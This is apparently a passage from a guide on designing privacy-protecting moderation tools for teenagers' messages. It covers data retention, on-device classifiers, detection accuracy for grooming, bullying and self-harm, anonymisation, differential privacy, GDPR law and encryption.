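1. Name one purpose that is narrow enough to test. Here it is to recognise bullying in the teenager's messages and offer the teenager help.
2. List the fields that this purpose needs. For each field, ask which decision would come out differently without it.
3. Drop every other field. This means not collecting it at all, because data that a company collects and merely hides from view can still leak.
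4. Set a deletion date for each remaining field. The date should also apply to backups, error logs and any copies that human reviewers hold.
5. Bar other uses, with technical limits where possible. If the software cannot export messages, nobody at the company can quietly start using them for advertising.

The table works through the 15-year-old's case, assuming that the classifier runs on the phone. The periods are judgements, not legal limits.

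| Field | Why the tool needs it | What the tool keeps | When it deletes this | Barred uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message text | To recognise insults and threats in context | No copy of its own, since the messages are already on the phone | Working text goes as soon as there is a label | Training models, advertising |
| Sender | To tell whether the same people keep doing it | A random code for each sender | After 30 days | Mapping the teenager's friendships |
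| Time | To tell whether it has gone on for weeks | The date but not the hour | After 30 days | Working out when the teenager sleeps |
| Location | No need | Nothing | Nothing to delete | All |
| Risk label | To choose a warning | The category | After 30 days, or sooner if it proves wrong | School discipline, advertising |
| Alert record | To show what the tool told an adult | Date, category and recipient, without the text | After 90 days, or when any complaint ends | Rating the teenager's future risk |

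Whether a tool needs location data depends on its purpose, so the operator has to define the purpose first. One researcher interviewed by Ma and colleagues wanted messages tagged with their location, so that a contact from far away would stand out. That might help a tool that looks for adult strangers, but probably not one that looks for the 15-year-old's bullies, who are classmates. An operator with both purposes should go through the procedure once for each, and use location only for the one that needs it.

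The retention period is 30 days because the insults have lasted for weeks. Bark's 15 days would be too short to show a month of bullying, while Gaggle keeps incidents until a student leaves the district, which is far longer than this purpose requires. The alert record is kept for longer than 30 days so that a teenager contesting a false alert can show that the tool sent it.

### Phone, home device or company server

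| | Teenager's phone | Device in the home | Company's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good on some narrow tasks, weak on others | Better if the device can run a larger model | Can use the largest models |
| Cost | Battery, storage and a fairly recent phone | The family buys and maintains the device | The operator pays to check five million messages a day |
| Updating | Each phone has to download the new version | Each household has to keep the device connected | The operator updates one system for everyone |
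| Exposure to a breach | One teenager's messages | One household's traffic | Potentially every user's messages |
| Who can inspect the data | Anyone who can unlock the phone | Whoever administers the device, usually a guardian | Company staff, contractors and authorities with a legal order |

Modern phones can run a small language model, though slowly. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) cites tests in which compressed models with fewer than 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) produced 5 to 15 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on smartphones. *Compact LLM Deployment and World Model Assisted Offloading in Mobile Edge Computing* (2026) gives 2 to 3 tokens a second for a model with 8 billion parameters on a phone, and 8 to 10 on a laptop with a graphics card. These speeds would be tedious in a chatbot, but a classifier's answer can be a single word. The phone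 also has to process the conversation, which takes time, so checking every message with the larger model could still drain the battery.

Small models also make mistakes that large ones rarely make. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes adding a small model to a mobile word game, reports that models with fewer than 3 billion parameters may cut an answer off halfway or put the wrong values into the right format. Such errors spoil a hint in a game, but a moderation tool that discards unreadable answers could miss a threat. Developers therefore need to count those failures as missed cases when they measure sensitivity.

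Local analysis is only partly private. It protects the teenager from the company and from anyone who breaks into the company's server, but a guardian can often open the phone and nearly always controls the router. For a teenager with an abusive parent, records on a server the parent cannot access may be safer than records at home. Local analysis also doesn't limit where the results go, since a classifier on the phone can send an alert to a parent or school just as one on a server can.

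### The Cybersafety Family Advice Suite

*A Privacy-Preserving Architecture for the Protection of Adolescents in Online Social Networks* (Charalambous, Papagiannis and colleagues, 2020) describes the Cybersafety Family Advice Suite, a three-part system built around a device in the home. This device, called a *proxy*, is a small computer connected to the home router that receives web traffic before it reaches the child's browser. A browser add-on informs the child, and a central server trains the classifiers and sends them to each family's proxy.

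When the child opens Facebook, the proxy decrypts the page and separates it into chats, posts and pictures. It stores each item in its own database and runs the classifier for that type of item. If the result is above a threshold, an avatar chosen by the child displays a warning in the browser. The proxy can also notify the guardian, within limits the child has approved. The child can report a wrong label or flag something the classifier missed. The visibility settings expire every six months, so the family has to discuss them again.

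The proxy sends data to the central server for training only if both child and guardian agree. They can share nothing, share posts and friends' profiles, or share private chats as well, and they can choose whether to anonymise the data. Requiring both to agree is a good rule for any tool, because neither can share the child's messages without the other's consent.

If the proxy stops working, however, the add-on sends the child's social media traffic to the central server, which analyses and then deletes it. A hardware fault therefore sends private messages out of the home even if the family chose to share nothing. It would be safer to pause the analysis and tell both parent and child that it has stopped. The proxy also gives a bot-detection service built by other researchers the names of Twitter accounts the child visits.

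Running the classifier at home didn't make its labels more sensible, either. To detect cyberbullying, it estimated how angry, frustrated and sad the child was during a chat, and warned that the chat seemed toxic if any score exceeded 65%. The 15-year-old confiding in a friend could easily score above that, and the Suite would then warn them that the chat seemed toxic even though it was helping them.

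Charalambous and colleagues carried out only an early evaluation. Thirty minors aged 12 to 16 and 12 guardians tried the Suite and answered questionnaires. Most of the minors said they would allow it to notify their guardians, and all the guardians thought it could improve safety. The researchers did not measure how many real dangers it caught. They tested its speed with four users and ran the proxy on a rented Google cloud machine, so the test did not show that a small device at home could do the work. The Suite also covered only Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in a browser, whereas teenagers now do much of their messaging in phone apps, often away from the home network.

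Later projects have similar aims but different designs. MOSafely, which is not a direct successor, uses uploaded files instead of a proxy, though Ma and colleagues now recommend analysing messages locally. Other researchers run the classifier on the phone, so its usefulness depends on how much a small model can detect.

### How well small models detect harm

**Grooming** is when an adult gains a minor's trust in order to exploit them sexually. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier designed to learn from messages that stay on each user's device. It examines overlapping runs of messages and raises a warning when enough of the last ten runs look like grooming. It caught 85% of the grooming conversations and wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless ones. A version trained on a central server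 caught 95% but wrongly flagged 7%. With both adjusted to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the local version caught 78% and the central one 83%. That five-point loss is modest compared with the benefit of keeping children's conversations off a server.

Both figures are probably too optimistic for real use. The grooming conversations came from decoys, adult volunteers who posed as children to catch offenders and often tried to get them to be explicit. *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025) found that models performed differently on conversations with real victims, police officers and decoys, because offenders used different amounts of coded language with each group.

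The harmless conversations were also very short. In a test set drawn from the same collection, harmless conversations averaged 36 turns and grooming conversations 2,050 (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*). A classifier that checks successive groups of messages has far more chances to raise a false alarm in a years-long friendship than in a 36-turn chat.

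For detecting bullying, the evidence favours running the analysis on a good home computer rather than a phone. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three models that anyone can download with four commercial ones on whether they could identify rude, intolerant or threatening posts on the social network Bluesky. Each downloadable model fits on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. These models caught 81% to 97% of the offending posts (sensitivity), against 72% to 98% for the commercial ones. They correctly left alone 91% to 100% of the harmless posts (specificity), against 93% to 99% for the commercial ones.

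At 91% specificity, a teenager with 50 harmless messages a day would get four or five false warnings daily. At 99%, they would get one every two days. Chou and colleagues also left out replies, so the models classified only standalone posts, even though whether an insult is bullying depends largely on the exchange around it.

A model built for safety isn't necessarily better. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that two open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items, respectively. In one of the benchmark's examples, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters failed to flag a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which contains no slur. Polite messages that exclude a classmate could go undetected in the same way.

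**Self-harm.** *Menta* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 4 billion parameters that was trained on Reddit posts and run on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, where it used about 3 gigabytes of memory. It identified stress with 82% accuracy and depression with 80%, about as well as two models more than three times its size. It did much worse at judging whether a user showed any sign of suicide risk, with 51% accuracy compared with 73% and 87% for the larger models. About 78% of the users in the data did show some sign, so always answering "at risk" would have been more accurate than using the model.

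*Beyond Scale* (2025) is more favourable and finds small models comparable to GPT-4 on mental health tasks. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence of how small models compare with the large ones available in late 2026.

In the most relevant study, *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) compared a list of words and phrases adapted to teenage language with GPT-4o mini, a low-cost cloud model. They tested both on 171,468 entries that 22 adolescents had typed on their phones. People had labelled the entries, and 0.44% concerned suicide. Both methods caught 86% of these, but 57% of the entries flagged by the list did concern suicide, against 36% of those flagged by GPT-4o mini. A word list also needs so little computing power that any phone can run one. However, the comparison favours the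 list, because the researchers had adapted it to teenagers' messages but gave GPT-4o mini only a few examples. Newer models may also do better.

Detecting that an entry concerns suicide is also much easier than detecting that the teenager is in danger. Trained staff read entries from one group of participants and judged that only about 14.5% of those concerning suicide expressed genuine, current and active thoughts or behaviour by the teenager. About 20% were jokes or exaggeration. In a second group, which was younger and at lower risk, only 0.06% of entries concerned suicide, and the list's F1 score fell from 68% to 40%.

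A word list should therefore not trigger alerts by itself, but it works well as a first filter. When Bloom and colleagues had GPT-4o mini check the list's flags, the two steps together distinguished teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour from the others better than the list alone did. On a phone, this arrangement would save battery and limit how much private writing the larger model reads. The operator would have to update the list regularly, because teenagers' slang changes and some of them adjust their wording when they know software is checking it.

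### When deleting data costs safety

Bullying and grooming usually develop over time, which is the best reason to keep more data than a strict reading of data minimisation would allow. *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026) describes cyberbullying as sustained behaviour that rarely consists of one remark. A tool that deleted everything each night could not connect insults repeated over a month. An and colleagues explain that offenders often begin by exchanging personal information in what resembles ordinary conversation. In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025), a system that used the surrounding conversation outperformed standard toxicity classifiers trained mainly on public posts.

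However, giving a classifier more text doesn't always make it more accurate. MOSafely's classifiers did worse on whole conversations than on single messages when detecting cyberbullying, but slightly better when detecting sexual content.

It is also unclear how many days of history a tool should keep. *In their own words* examined what five adolescents hospitalized during a suicidal crisis had written on their phones. In the ten days before they were hospitalized, four of them wrote more about suicide and more negatively in general. But similar changes also appeared at other times, and five cases are too few to establish a retention period. They do suggest that a tool should look for changes from a teenager's usual writing, which it could do by keeping a daily count of flagged messages instead of the messages themselves. The counts are still sensitive, so they should stay on the phone and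 expire after 30 days, as the labels do.

Running the classifier on the phone removes much of this conflict, because the message history is already there. When a new insult arrives, the tool can reread the recent conversation and then discard its working text, whereas a server would need a second copy of the whole history. The conflict returns when the teenager deletes a conversation. A hidden backup would help if someone manipulating the teenager had told them to delete the conversation, but it would also prevent teenagers from ever really deleting anything. Keeping the daily count is a better compromise, since it would still show that something had been happening. The tool could also offer to save messages that the teenager selects, in a place only they can open, in case they later want to show the school.

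Using a 13-year-old's account, a tester for Common Sense Media described symptoms of psychosis to ChatGPT, then said it had been a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT removed the details from its memory and recommended speaking to an adult. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to treat such a request as a possible safety concern. That is sensible if ChatGPT responds by offering help again, but much harder to defend if asking for privacy leads to an alert.

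A moderation tool should respond to an explicit message even when the account has no history, and use history for cases that no single message reveals. Common Sense Media's testers received no alerts from new accounts but did receive a few from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can start, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. If alerts depend on accumulated history, a teenager could lose protection by deleting old chats, and one who speaks openly for the first time might have no protection.

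### Training on teenagers' chats by default

Companies can also keep teenagers' writing to improve their models, and the default setting matters a great deal because many people never change it. Common Sense Media found that OpenAI can use teenagers' ChatGPT conversations, like adults', to train its models unless the teenager or a parent opts out. OpenAI's help page for parents confirms this, listing the setting "Improve the model for everyone" as enabled.

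Teenagers with a linked account have less control over whether their conversations are used for training than those without one. A linked guardian manages the setting, so a 16-year-old who objects has to either persuade the guardian or unlink the accounts and lose any safety alerts. Opting out of training should not require giving up a safety feature.

Opting out late is also less effective because, according to Common Sense Media, a deletion request only keeps data out of future training. A teenager who finds the setting after a year can't remove that year's conversations from models OpenAI has already trained. OpenAI has described a filter that removes details such as names, addresses and passwords, but Common Sense Media could not find a binding commitment to apply it to users' chats. The filter also doesn't cover health information or precise location, and a conversation that mentions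 an illness and a particular school may identify a teenager even without a name.

There is a serious argument for using teenagers' messages. Bloom and colleagues' list outperformed existing lists that weren't adapted to young people, and Chehbouni and colleagues blame slow progress in detecting grooming on a lack of realistic conversations. If only a few volunteers contribute, a classifier may learn the language of confident, well-supported teenagers and misclassify other teenagers' messages.

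This justifies asking teenagers for data to improve safety classifiers, but not a default that lets a company use their conversations to improve its models in general. The messaging tool could leave training off and ask the 15-year-old only after they correct a wrong label. It would show the exact words it would use, with the friend's replies removed, and send nothing unless the teenager agreed. For teenagers below the age of digital consent, a guardian would also have to agree, as in the Family Advice Suite, but should never agree in the teenager's place.

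## Anonymising the data that is kept

A classifier on the teenager's phone can check most messages without sending anything to the operator, but the operator still has two good reasons to keep some data. One is to correct the classifier. If the 15-year-old reports that the messaging tool mislabelled a message, the software can learn from the mistake only by using that message in some form. The other reason is to publish statistics. Parents and regulators can't judge a tool if its operator never reveals how many warnings it shows or how often teenagers reject them as wrong.

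Neither purpose requires the operator to know who the teenager is, but the details that make a message useful for training often also identify its writer.

### Why removing the name is not enough

Suppose the 15-year-old's message mentions fencing practice. The operator deletes the name and stores this invented record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Age | 15 |
| School | Hillcrest School |
| Time | Tuesday 3 March, 9:40 p.m. |
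| Hobby | Competitive fencing |
| Label | Target of bullying |

Of the tool's 100,000 users, 200 might attend Hillcrest. Perhaps 40 of those are 15, and eight of the 40 were writing at 9:40 that evening. If only one of the eight is a fencer, only that person matches the record. Any classmate who knows about the fencing can work out who it is and so learn the label.

Researchers have known for decades that people can be identified from data that doesn't include their names. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known finding that zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population, and a study of mobile phone data in which four places and times singled out 95% of people.

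Replacing the name with a code makes the record pseudonymised, not anonymous. If the operator puts the same code on every message from one teenager, the record also becomes more revealing over time. After a month it might include a birthday, a brother's name and the bus the teenager takes to school.

A teenager's friends and family already know most of the details needed to recognise the teenager's record. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) list partners, friends and neighbours among the people who might identify someone, but add that these people often have little access to the data itself. That limited access offers less protection when the operator sends reports to schools and parents.

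### Redaction and what language models can recover

*Redaction* means deleting or masking identifying details in a text. Redaction software can only remove the details it recognises. If it catches 99% of names, and 10,000 conversations contain five names each, 500 names will remain. Nicknames and misspellings are especially easy to miss. The software also has to use the same label for a person throughout a conversation, such as "Person A", or the classifier can't be trained to identify who insulted whom.

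Removing every name still leaves details such as a teenager's school and hobbies. Lermen and colleagues tested how well language models can identify people from such details. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model summarised each person's posts, removing direct identifiers such as names, usernames and personal links but keeping details such as institutions and interests. The researchers then gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web.

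The agent correctly named 226 people (67%) and wrongly named 25, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent correctly named between 25% and 52% of the users, and between 72% and 90% of its answers were right.

A test on published interviews was closer to what a moderation company might do with its data. Anthropic had released conversations with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with parts redacted to protect the participants. In an earlier experiment, a researcher named Li tried to identify 24 of the scientists and succeeded with six. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 who had discussed their past research, and judged that their agent identified nine correctly and two wrongly. They had to check the matches by hand, so the true success rate is uncertain.

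The researchers also built software to match people across two large collections of text. When they set it so that 99% of its matches were correct, it matched 45.1% of the Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles. An older method, adapted from one that identified people by their film ratings, matched 0.1%. Linking a person's accounts across Reddit's film communities was much harder, and the new software found only 2.8% of those matches at the same precision.

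These figures probably overstate the risk to a typical forum user. People who link their account to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, and in the main matching tests everyone had a match to find. Few 15-year-olds have a LinkedIn profile or published research for an agent to find. But private chats contain more personal detail than posts on a technology forum, and a classmate might recognise the writer without searching the web. Agents have also improved since these experiments.

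Redaction is still worth doing because it limits what a careless employee or a thief can learn at a glance. But the operator should continue to protect redacted conversations as personal data. The filter OpenAI has described for personal details, for example, would leave the Hillcrest record unchanged.

### Hiding one teenager in a group

A dataset has *k-anonymity* if each person in it shares their combination of identifying details with at least *k* − 1 others. The operator achieves this by making details vaguer or removing them. For the Hillcrest record, it could replace the age with "13 to 15", the school with the county, and the time with "March", then delete the hobby. If at least 20 people in the dataset now share those details, someone who knows these details about the 15-year-old still can't tell which of the matching records is theirs.

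Someone may not need to know which record belongs to a teenager to learn sensitive information about them. If all 20 records in a group have the label "target of bullying", anyone who knows that a 15-year-old is in the group learns that the label applies to them. The EDPB gives a similar example about a workplace survey. A manager who learns that the whole team answered and that nobody gave a score above 3 out of 5 knows that every team member is critical.

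Two releases that each look safe can also reveal one person's data when combined. In another of the EDPB's examples, a company reports that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. A second report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them together earn €480,000, so the sixth must earn €70,000. A moderation company could make the same mistake by telling a school that 12 pupils received a self-harm warning and that 11 of them were outside the fencing club.

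K-anonymity covers only the details that the operator considered identifying. It works for short tables with a few broad columns, but it can't protect conversations, because almost every long message is unique. Even if an operator makes the table around a message 20-anonymous, so that each row matches at least 19 others on those details, the text can still reveal who wrote it.

### Differential privacy

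*Differential privacy* limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. The operator adds a measured amount of randomness, so that the result would be almost as likely if that person's data had not been there. Formally, a procedure M is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set of possible results S and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0, the result would not depend on anyone's data and would be useless.

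Unlike k-anonymity, this guarantee holds no matter what else an attacker knows. But it doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions about groups. If the statistics show that bullying is common at Hillcrest, people may suspect that any pupil there has experienced it, including one who never used the tool.

Suppose the tool asks 1,000 teenagers whether anyone bullied them this month. Each phone sends the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false answer with probability 1/4. A bullied teenager's phone therefore sends "yes" with probability 3/4, and any other teenager's phone does so with probability 1/4. The first probability is three times the second, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

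If 10% of the teenagers were bullied, a "yes" from the 15-year-old's phone raises the chance that they were bullied from 10% to 25%. The operator can't be sure about any individual, even if it keeps every answer forever, but it can estimate how many were bullied. It should receive about 75 "yes" answers from the 100 bullied teenagers and 225 from the other 900, or 300 in all. If nobody had been bullied, it would expect 250. Each bullied teenager adds half a "yes" on average, so the operator subtracts 250 from 300 and doubles the result to get 100. Chance typically moves this estimate by about 27 in either direction.

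An operator that holds the true data can add much less noise than one that collects only randomised data. Suppose it publishes how many teenagers received a bullying warning each week and counts each teenager only once, so one person can change the count by at most one. To release the count at ε = 0.5, the operator can add a random number from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero, with a scale of 1/0.5 = 2. The published figure will be off by two on average, which hardly matters if the true count is 400. No teenager's presence in the data can make any published figure more than e^0.5 (about 1.65) times as likely as it would be without them.

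The protection weakens over time because the operator publishes a new count every week. Under *basic composition*, the rule for combining releases about the same people, the values of ε add up, so the total after 52 weeks is 52 × 0.5 = 26. Since e^26 is about 200 billion, the guarantee for the year means almost nothing. Random errors tend to cancel out, so someone who averaged 52 noisy counts of the same 400 teenagers would usually be wrong by less than one.

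The total of 26 applies to a teenager who might appear in every count. The total is 0.5 for a teenager who received a warning in only one week, and 5 for one who received warnings in ten different weeks; e^5 is about 148. Teenagers with the longest-lasting problems therefore get the least protection.

The operator can avoid this by setting a total ε for the year and dividing it among the releases. With a total of 1, it could publish four quarterly counts at ε = 0.25, each with an average error of four, but a sudden rise in bullying might not become public for three months. To notice a rise sooner, the operator can watch the weekly counts internally, as long as it protects them as personal data.

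### Learning without collecting the messages

Statistics alone can't correct a classifier, which has to learn from examples. *Federated learning* lets it do so while the messages stay on each phone:

1. The server sends the current classifier to a group of phones.
2. Each phone trains its copy on local examples, such as labels the teenager has corrected.
3. The phones send back only the changes to the model's parameters.
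4. The server averages these changes, updates the classifier and starts again.

This guarantees that the server never receives the messages themselves, but the changes may still reveal something about them. If only one phone's messages contain a particular word, that phone may be the only one to change the parameters linked to that word. Operators can use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of many phones' changes. They can also limit the size of each phone's change and add noise, which gives differential privacy. Every round of training then adds to the total ε, just as every weekly count does.

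Federated learning can reduce a classifier's sensitivity somewhat, as it did for Chehbouni and colleagues' grooming classifier. It also makes bad corrections harder to spot, because an operator that can't see the messages has trouble telling whether a teenager has relabelled real bullying as teasing. The operator should therefore check each new version of the classifier against a separate set of reliably labelled messages before releasing it.

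*Synthetic data* is artificial data that imitates real data. An operator could train a language model on flagged conversations, generate thousands of invented ones, and give those to developers instead of the originals. This method does not guarantee anonymity by itself, because the model may memorise an unusual conversation and reproduce it. The EDPB warns that people can sometimes extract information about individuals by querying synthetic data or prompting an AI model.

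If the operator trains the model with differential privacy, the model's output has the same guarantee, however much text it generates. Alternatively, people can write invented conversations without consulting any real ones, which protects everyone. If adults write them, however, the classifier may learn to recognise adults imitating 15-year-olds rather than real teenagers. Invented conversations are therefore more useful for checking that the software works than for teaching it how teenagers talk.

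### Why rare crises are the hardest cases

All these methods protect a person best when many others in the data resemble them. Bullying affects enough teenagers for an operator to make each one hard to identify and still learn something from the data. A crisis involving suicide or self-harm might affect only one pupil in a school, and other pupils who already know that something happened that week could work out whose record it is.

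Suppose 5 of the 1,000 teenagers in the random-answer survey had such a crisis. The operator would expect 252.5 "yes" answers, compared with 250 if nobody had. But the number typically varies by about 14 through chance, so the operator couldn't tell whether there had been five crises or none. Adding noise to a count works better for a whole country than for one school. If a school's true count is one, noise with an average error of two could easily produce a published figure of zero or four.

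The other methods have similar trouble with rare cases. To make the data k-anonymous, the operator often has to delete rare records. A synthetic data generator may leave out crises because its training data contained so few, or it may copy one almost exactly. Differentially private training limits each teenager's influence on the model and adds noise, which can erase a pattern that appears in only a few people's messages.

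Even among the high-risk adolescents whom Bloom and colleagues studied, fewer than 1 in 200 phone entries concerned suicide. A privacy method that removes the influence of such rare examples may make the classifier worse at catching the cases where a missed warning would do the most harm. But weakening the method to keep their influence exposes the teenagers whom exposure would hurt most.

For rare crises, a small research study with teenagers who have agreed to take part is better than a supposedly anonymous collection of messages from every user. It is reasonable to want to keep crisis messages in full, since a better classifier could help many teenagers, but the teenagers who wrote them to friends didn't agree to their use in training software. In a study, researchers can keep the useful details, restrict access to a few named people, and treat the messages as personal data throughout.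 Such a study will still miss teenagers who don't want anyone to know about their crisis.

### When the law treats data as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so operators have a strong incentive to call their data anonymous. Under the EDPB's legal test, data is anonymous if it doesn't relate to a person, or if nobody can identify the person it relates to by means reasonably likely to be used. The chance of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice.

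The "means" of identifying a teenager include help from others, so they cover a company that can't identify the teenager itself but could easily hire someone who can. The assessment considers cost, time, available technology and foreseeable advances. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people, and the price of a few dollars per attempt in Lermen and colleagues' experiments supports this. Data that is anonymous today may therefore become personal data later, and the EDPB recommends rechecking it periodically.

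A contract, such as a university's signed promise not to identify anyone, helps only alongside technical protection. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify people, because motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident.

To apply the test, the EDPB suggests three checks. First, the data should contain no unique combination of details about one person, a check the Hillcrest record fails. Second, nobody should be able to link a record to information about the same person elsewhere. Third, nobody should be able to infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual from the data. One way to check an inference is to remove that individual's records and see whether someone could still make it, which is close to the comparison that defines differential privacy. Data that passes all three checks is anonymous, and data that fails any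 of them needs further analysis.

A dataset counts as anonymous only if nobody in it can be identified. If an operator anonymises the records of 9,999 teenagers but leaves one identifiable through a rare crisis, the whole dataset is subject to the GDPR unless the operator handles that record separately. Operators also shouldn't describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if someone can still identify the people in it.

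The guidelines are a draft. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the public could comment until 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

Whether data is anonymous can depend on who holds it. The leading case, *EDPS v SRB* (2025), arose from the 2017 failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes instead of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions use data. They said the SRB had not told them it would share their data with Deloitte.

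*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal* (2025), a press release of 4 September from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports that a personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, without any need to examine its content, purpose or effects. The Court also found that pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case, because pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But an organisation's duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether it could identify them when it collected the data, not on whether the recipient can. The Court sent the case back to the lower court.

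The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies the same reasoning to the GDPR. Suppose the messaging tool's operator sends coded records to a university for an independent study and keeps the key. The records remain personal data for the operator. They might be anonymous for the university, but only if it has no realistic way of identifying the teenagers from what they wrote. In either case, when the operator collects teenagers' messages, it must tell them about the university. If the university only analyses the records on the operator's behalf, they are personal data for the university too, because they are assessed from the operator's position.

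This approach has a sensible aim, since a researcher who can't identify anyone poses less risk than a company that can. It also gives companies a reason to underestimate how much their partners can find out. Lermen and colleagues' results suggest that operators who share conversations should assume the recipient can identify at least some of the writers.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a paragraph to the GDPR's definition of personal data, partly in response to the ruling. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed the proposed paragraph in a leaked draft of 20 February 2026. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had warned that the Commission's changes would "significantly narrow the concept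 of personal data."

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. Negotiations on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Until a new law passes, developers should work with the existing definition as the Court has interpreted it. The EDPB also adopted separate draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025 (Stalla-Bourdillon, *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*, 2025).

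### Choosing a method by purpose

An alert about a particular child cannot be anonymous, because the adult who receives it has to know which teenager may need help. The ChatGPT alerts that Common Sense Media received, for example, included the child's name. A tool that might send an alert later also has to keep some link between its results and the teenager. Operators should therefore never promise parents both anonymous monitoring and alerts about their own child.

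Moderation tools can limit what an alert reveals about people other than the child. At the lowest visibility setting in the Family Advice Suite, the guardian learns only that the child might be a victim of cyberbullying. The next setting can add the name of the suspected bully, and the highest adds a link to the relevant part of the chat. Charalambous and colleagues made the highest setting the default, but the lowest is enough for a guardian to start a conversation with the child.

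The choice of method depends on what the data is for. To help an individual teenager, the operator has to keep the data identifiable and restrict who sees it. If the data is only for improving the software, the messages should stay on the teenagers' phones where possible. If only totals are needed, the operator should publish totals with random noise added and nothing else.

| Purpose | Method | Status under the GDPR |
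|---|---|---|
| Alert an adult about a teenager | No anonymisation, but leave out the text and other people's names | Personal data |
| Let a teenager contest a label | A coded record, with the key stored separately | Personal data |
| Correct a classifier for common problems | Federated learning with secure aggregation and differential privacy | Messages and individual updates are personal data; the final model needs testing |
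| Have people review difficult examples | Redacted messages from teenagers who have agreed | Treat as personal data |
| Study rare crises | A small study with consent and strict access limits | Personal data |
| Publish national statistics | Differential privacy with a fixed total ε for the year | Probably anonymous if ε is small |
| Report to one school | Broad categories over long periods, or no report if numbers are small | Depends on what people at the school already know |
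| Check that new software runs | Conversations invented without using real ones | Not personal data if they describe no real person |

An operator that keeps data for several of these purposes should keep a separate dataset for each. A single dataset for all of them would have to include names for the alerts and full messages for the reviewers, so anyone who needed only the statistics would have access to both.

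## Encrypting messages while still checking them

Keeping alerts, messages and statistics in separate datasets helps only if someone who needs one of them can't open the others. Encryption can enforce that separation. It can also prevent the operator from reading teenagers' conversations, but a moderation service that can't read messages can't classify them.

### Whom each kind of encryption keeps out

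Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A company that advertises "encrypted" messages may mean any of three arrangements.

| Where the encryption applies | Whom it keeps out | Whom it does not keep out |
|---|---|---|
| In transit, between a device and the company's server | Other people on the same Wi-Fi, the internet provider | The company and anyone who breaks into its servers |
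| In storage, on the company's disks | Someone who steals a disk or a backup | Staff with access, an attacker with a staff login, authorities with a legal order |
| End to end, from the sender's device to the recipient's | The company, its reviewers and anyone who breaks into its servers | The other person in the conversation, anyone who can unlock either phone, monitoring software on either phone |

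If the messaging tool used only the first two, the 15-year-old's message about the bullying would be safe from a stranger in a café but not from a curious employee. End-to-end encryption would stop the employee too. It wouldn't hide that the teenager writes to the same friend every night, because the service has to know where to deliver each message. It also doesn't protect a copy that the phone uploads to an online backup if the backup company holds the key.

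### Who should hold the keys

A moderation tool also keeps its own records, such as labels and alerts. If the company holds the encryption key, it can restore the records after a teenager loses a phone, but it can also read them, and it may lose them in a breach or have to hand them over. A guardian with the key can open the records at any time, which turns a tool that only sends alerts into one that gives full access. A teenager who holds the only key has the most privacy, but may lose the key with the phone or give it up under pressure.

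For a tool that runs on the phone, the teenager should hold the key to the labels. The labels expire after 30 days anyway, so losing them does little harm. Alerts need a different key. The phone can encrypt each alert so that only the chosen adult's device can open it, and the company delivers it without reading it. But its staff can't check the alert for mistakes first, so the company has to choose between human review and alerts that no stranger sees.

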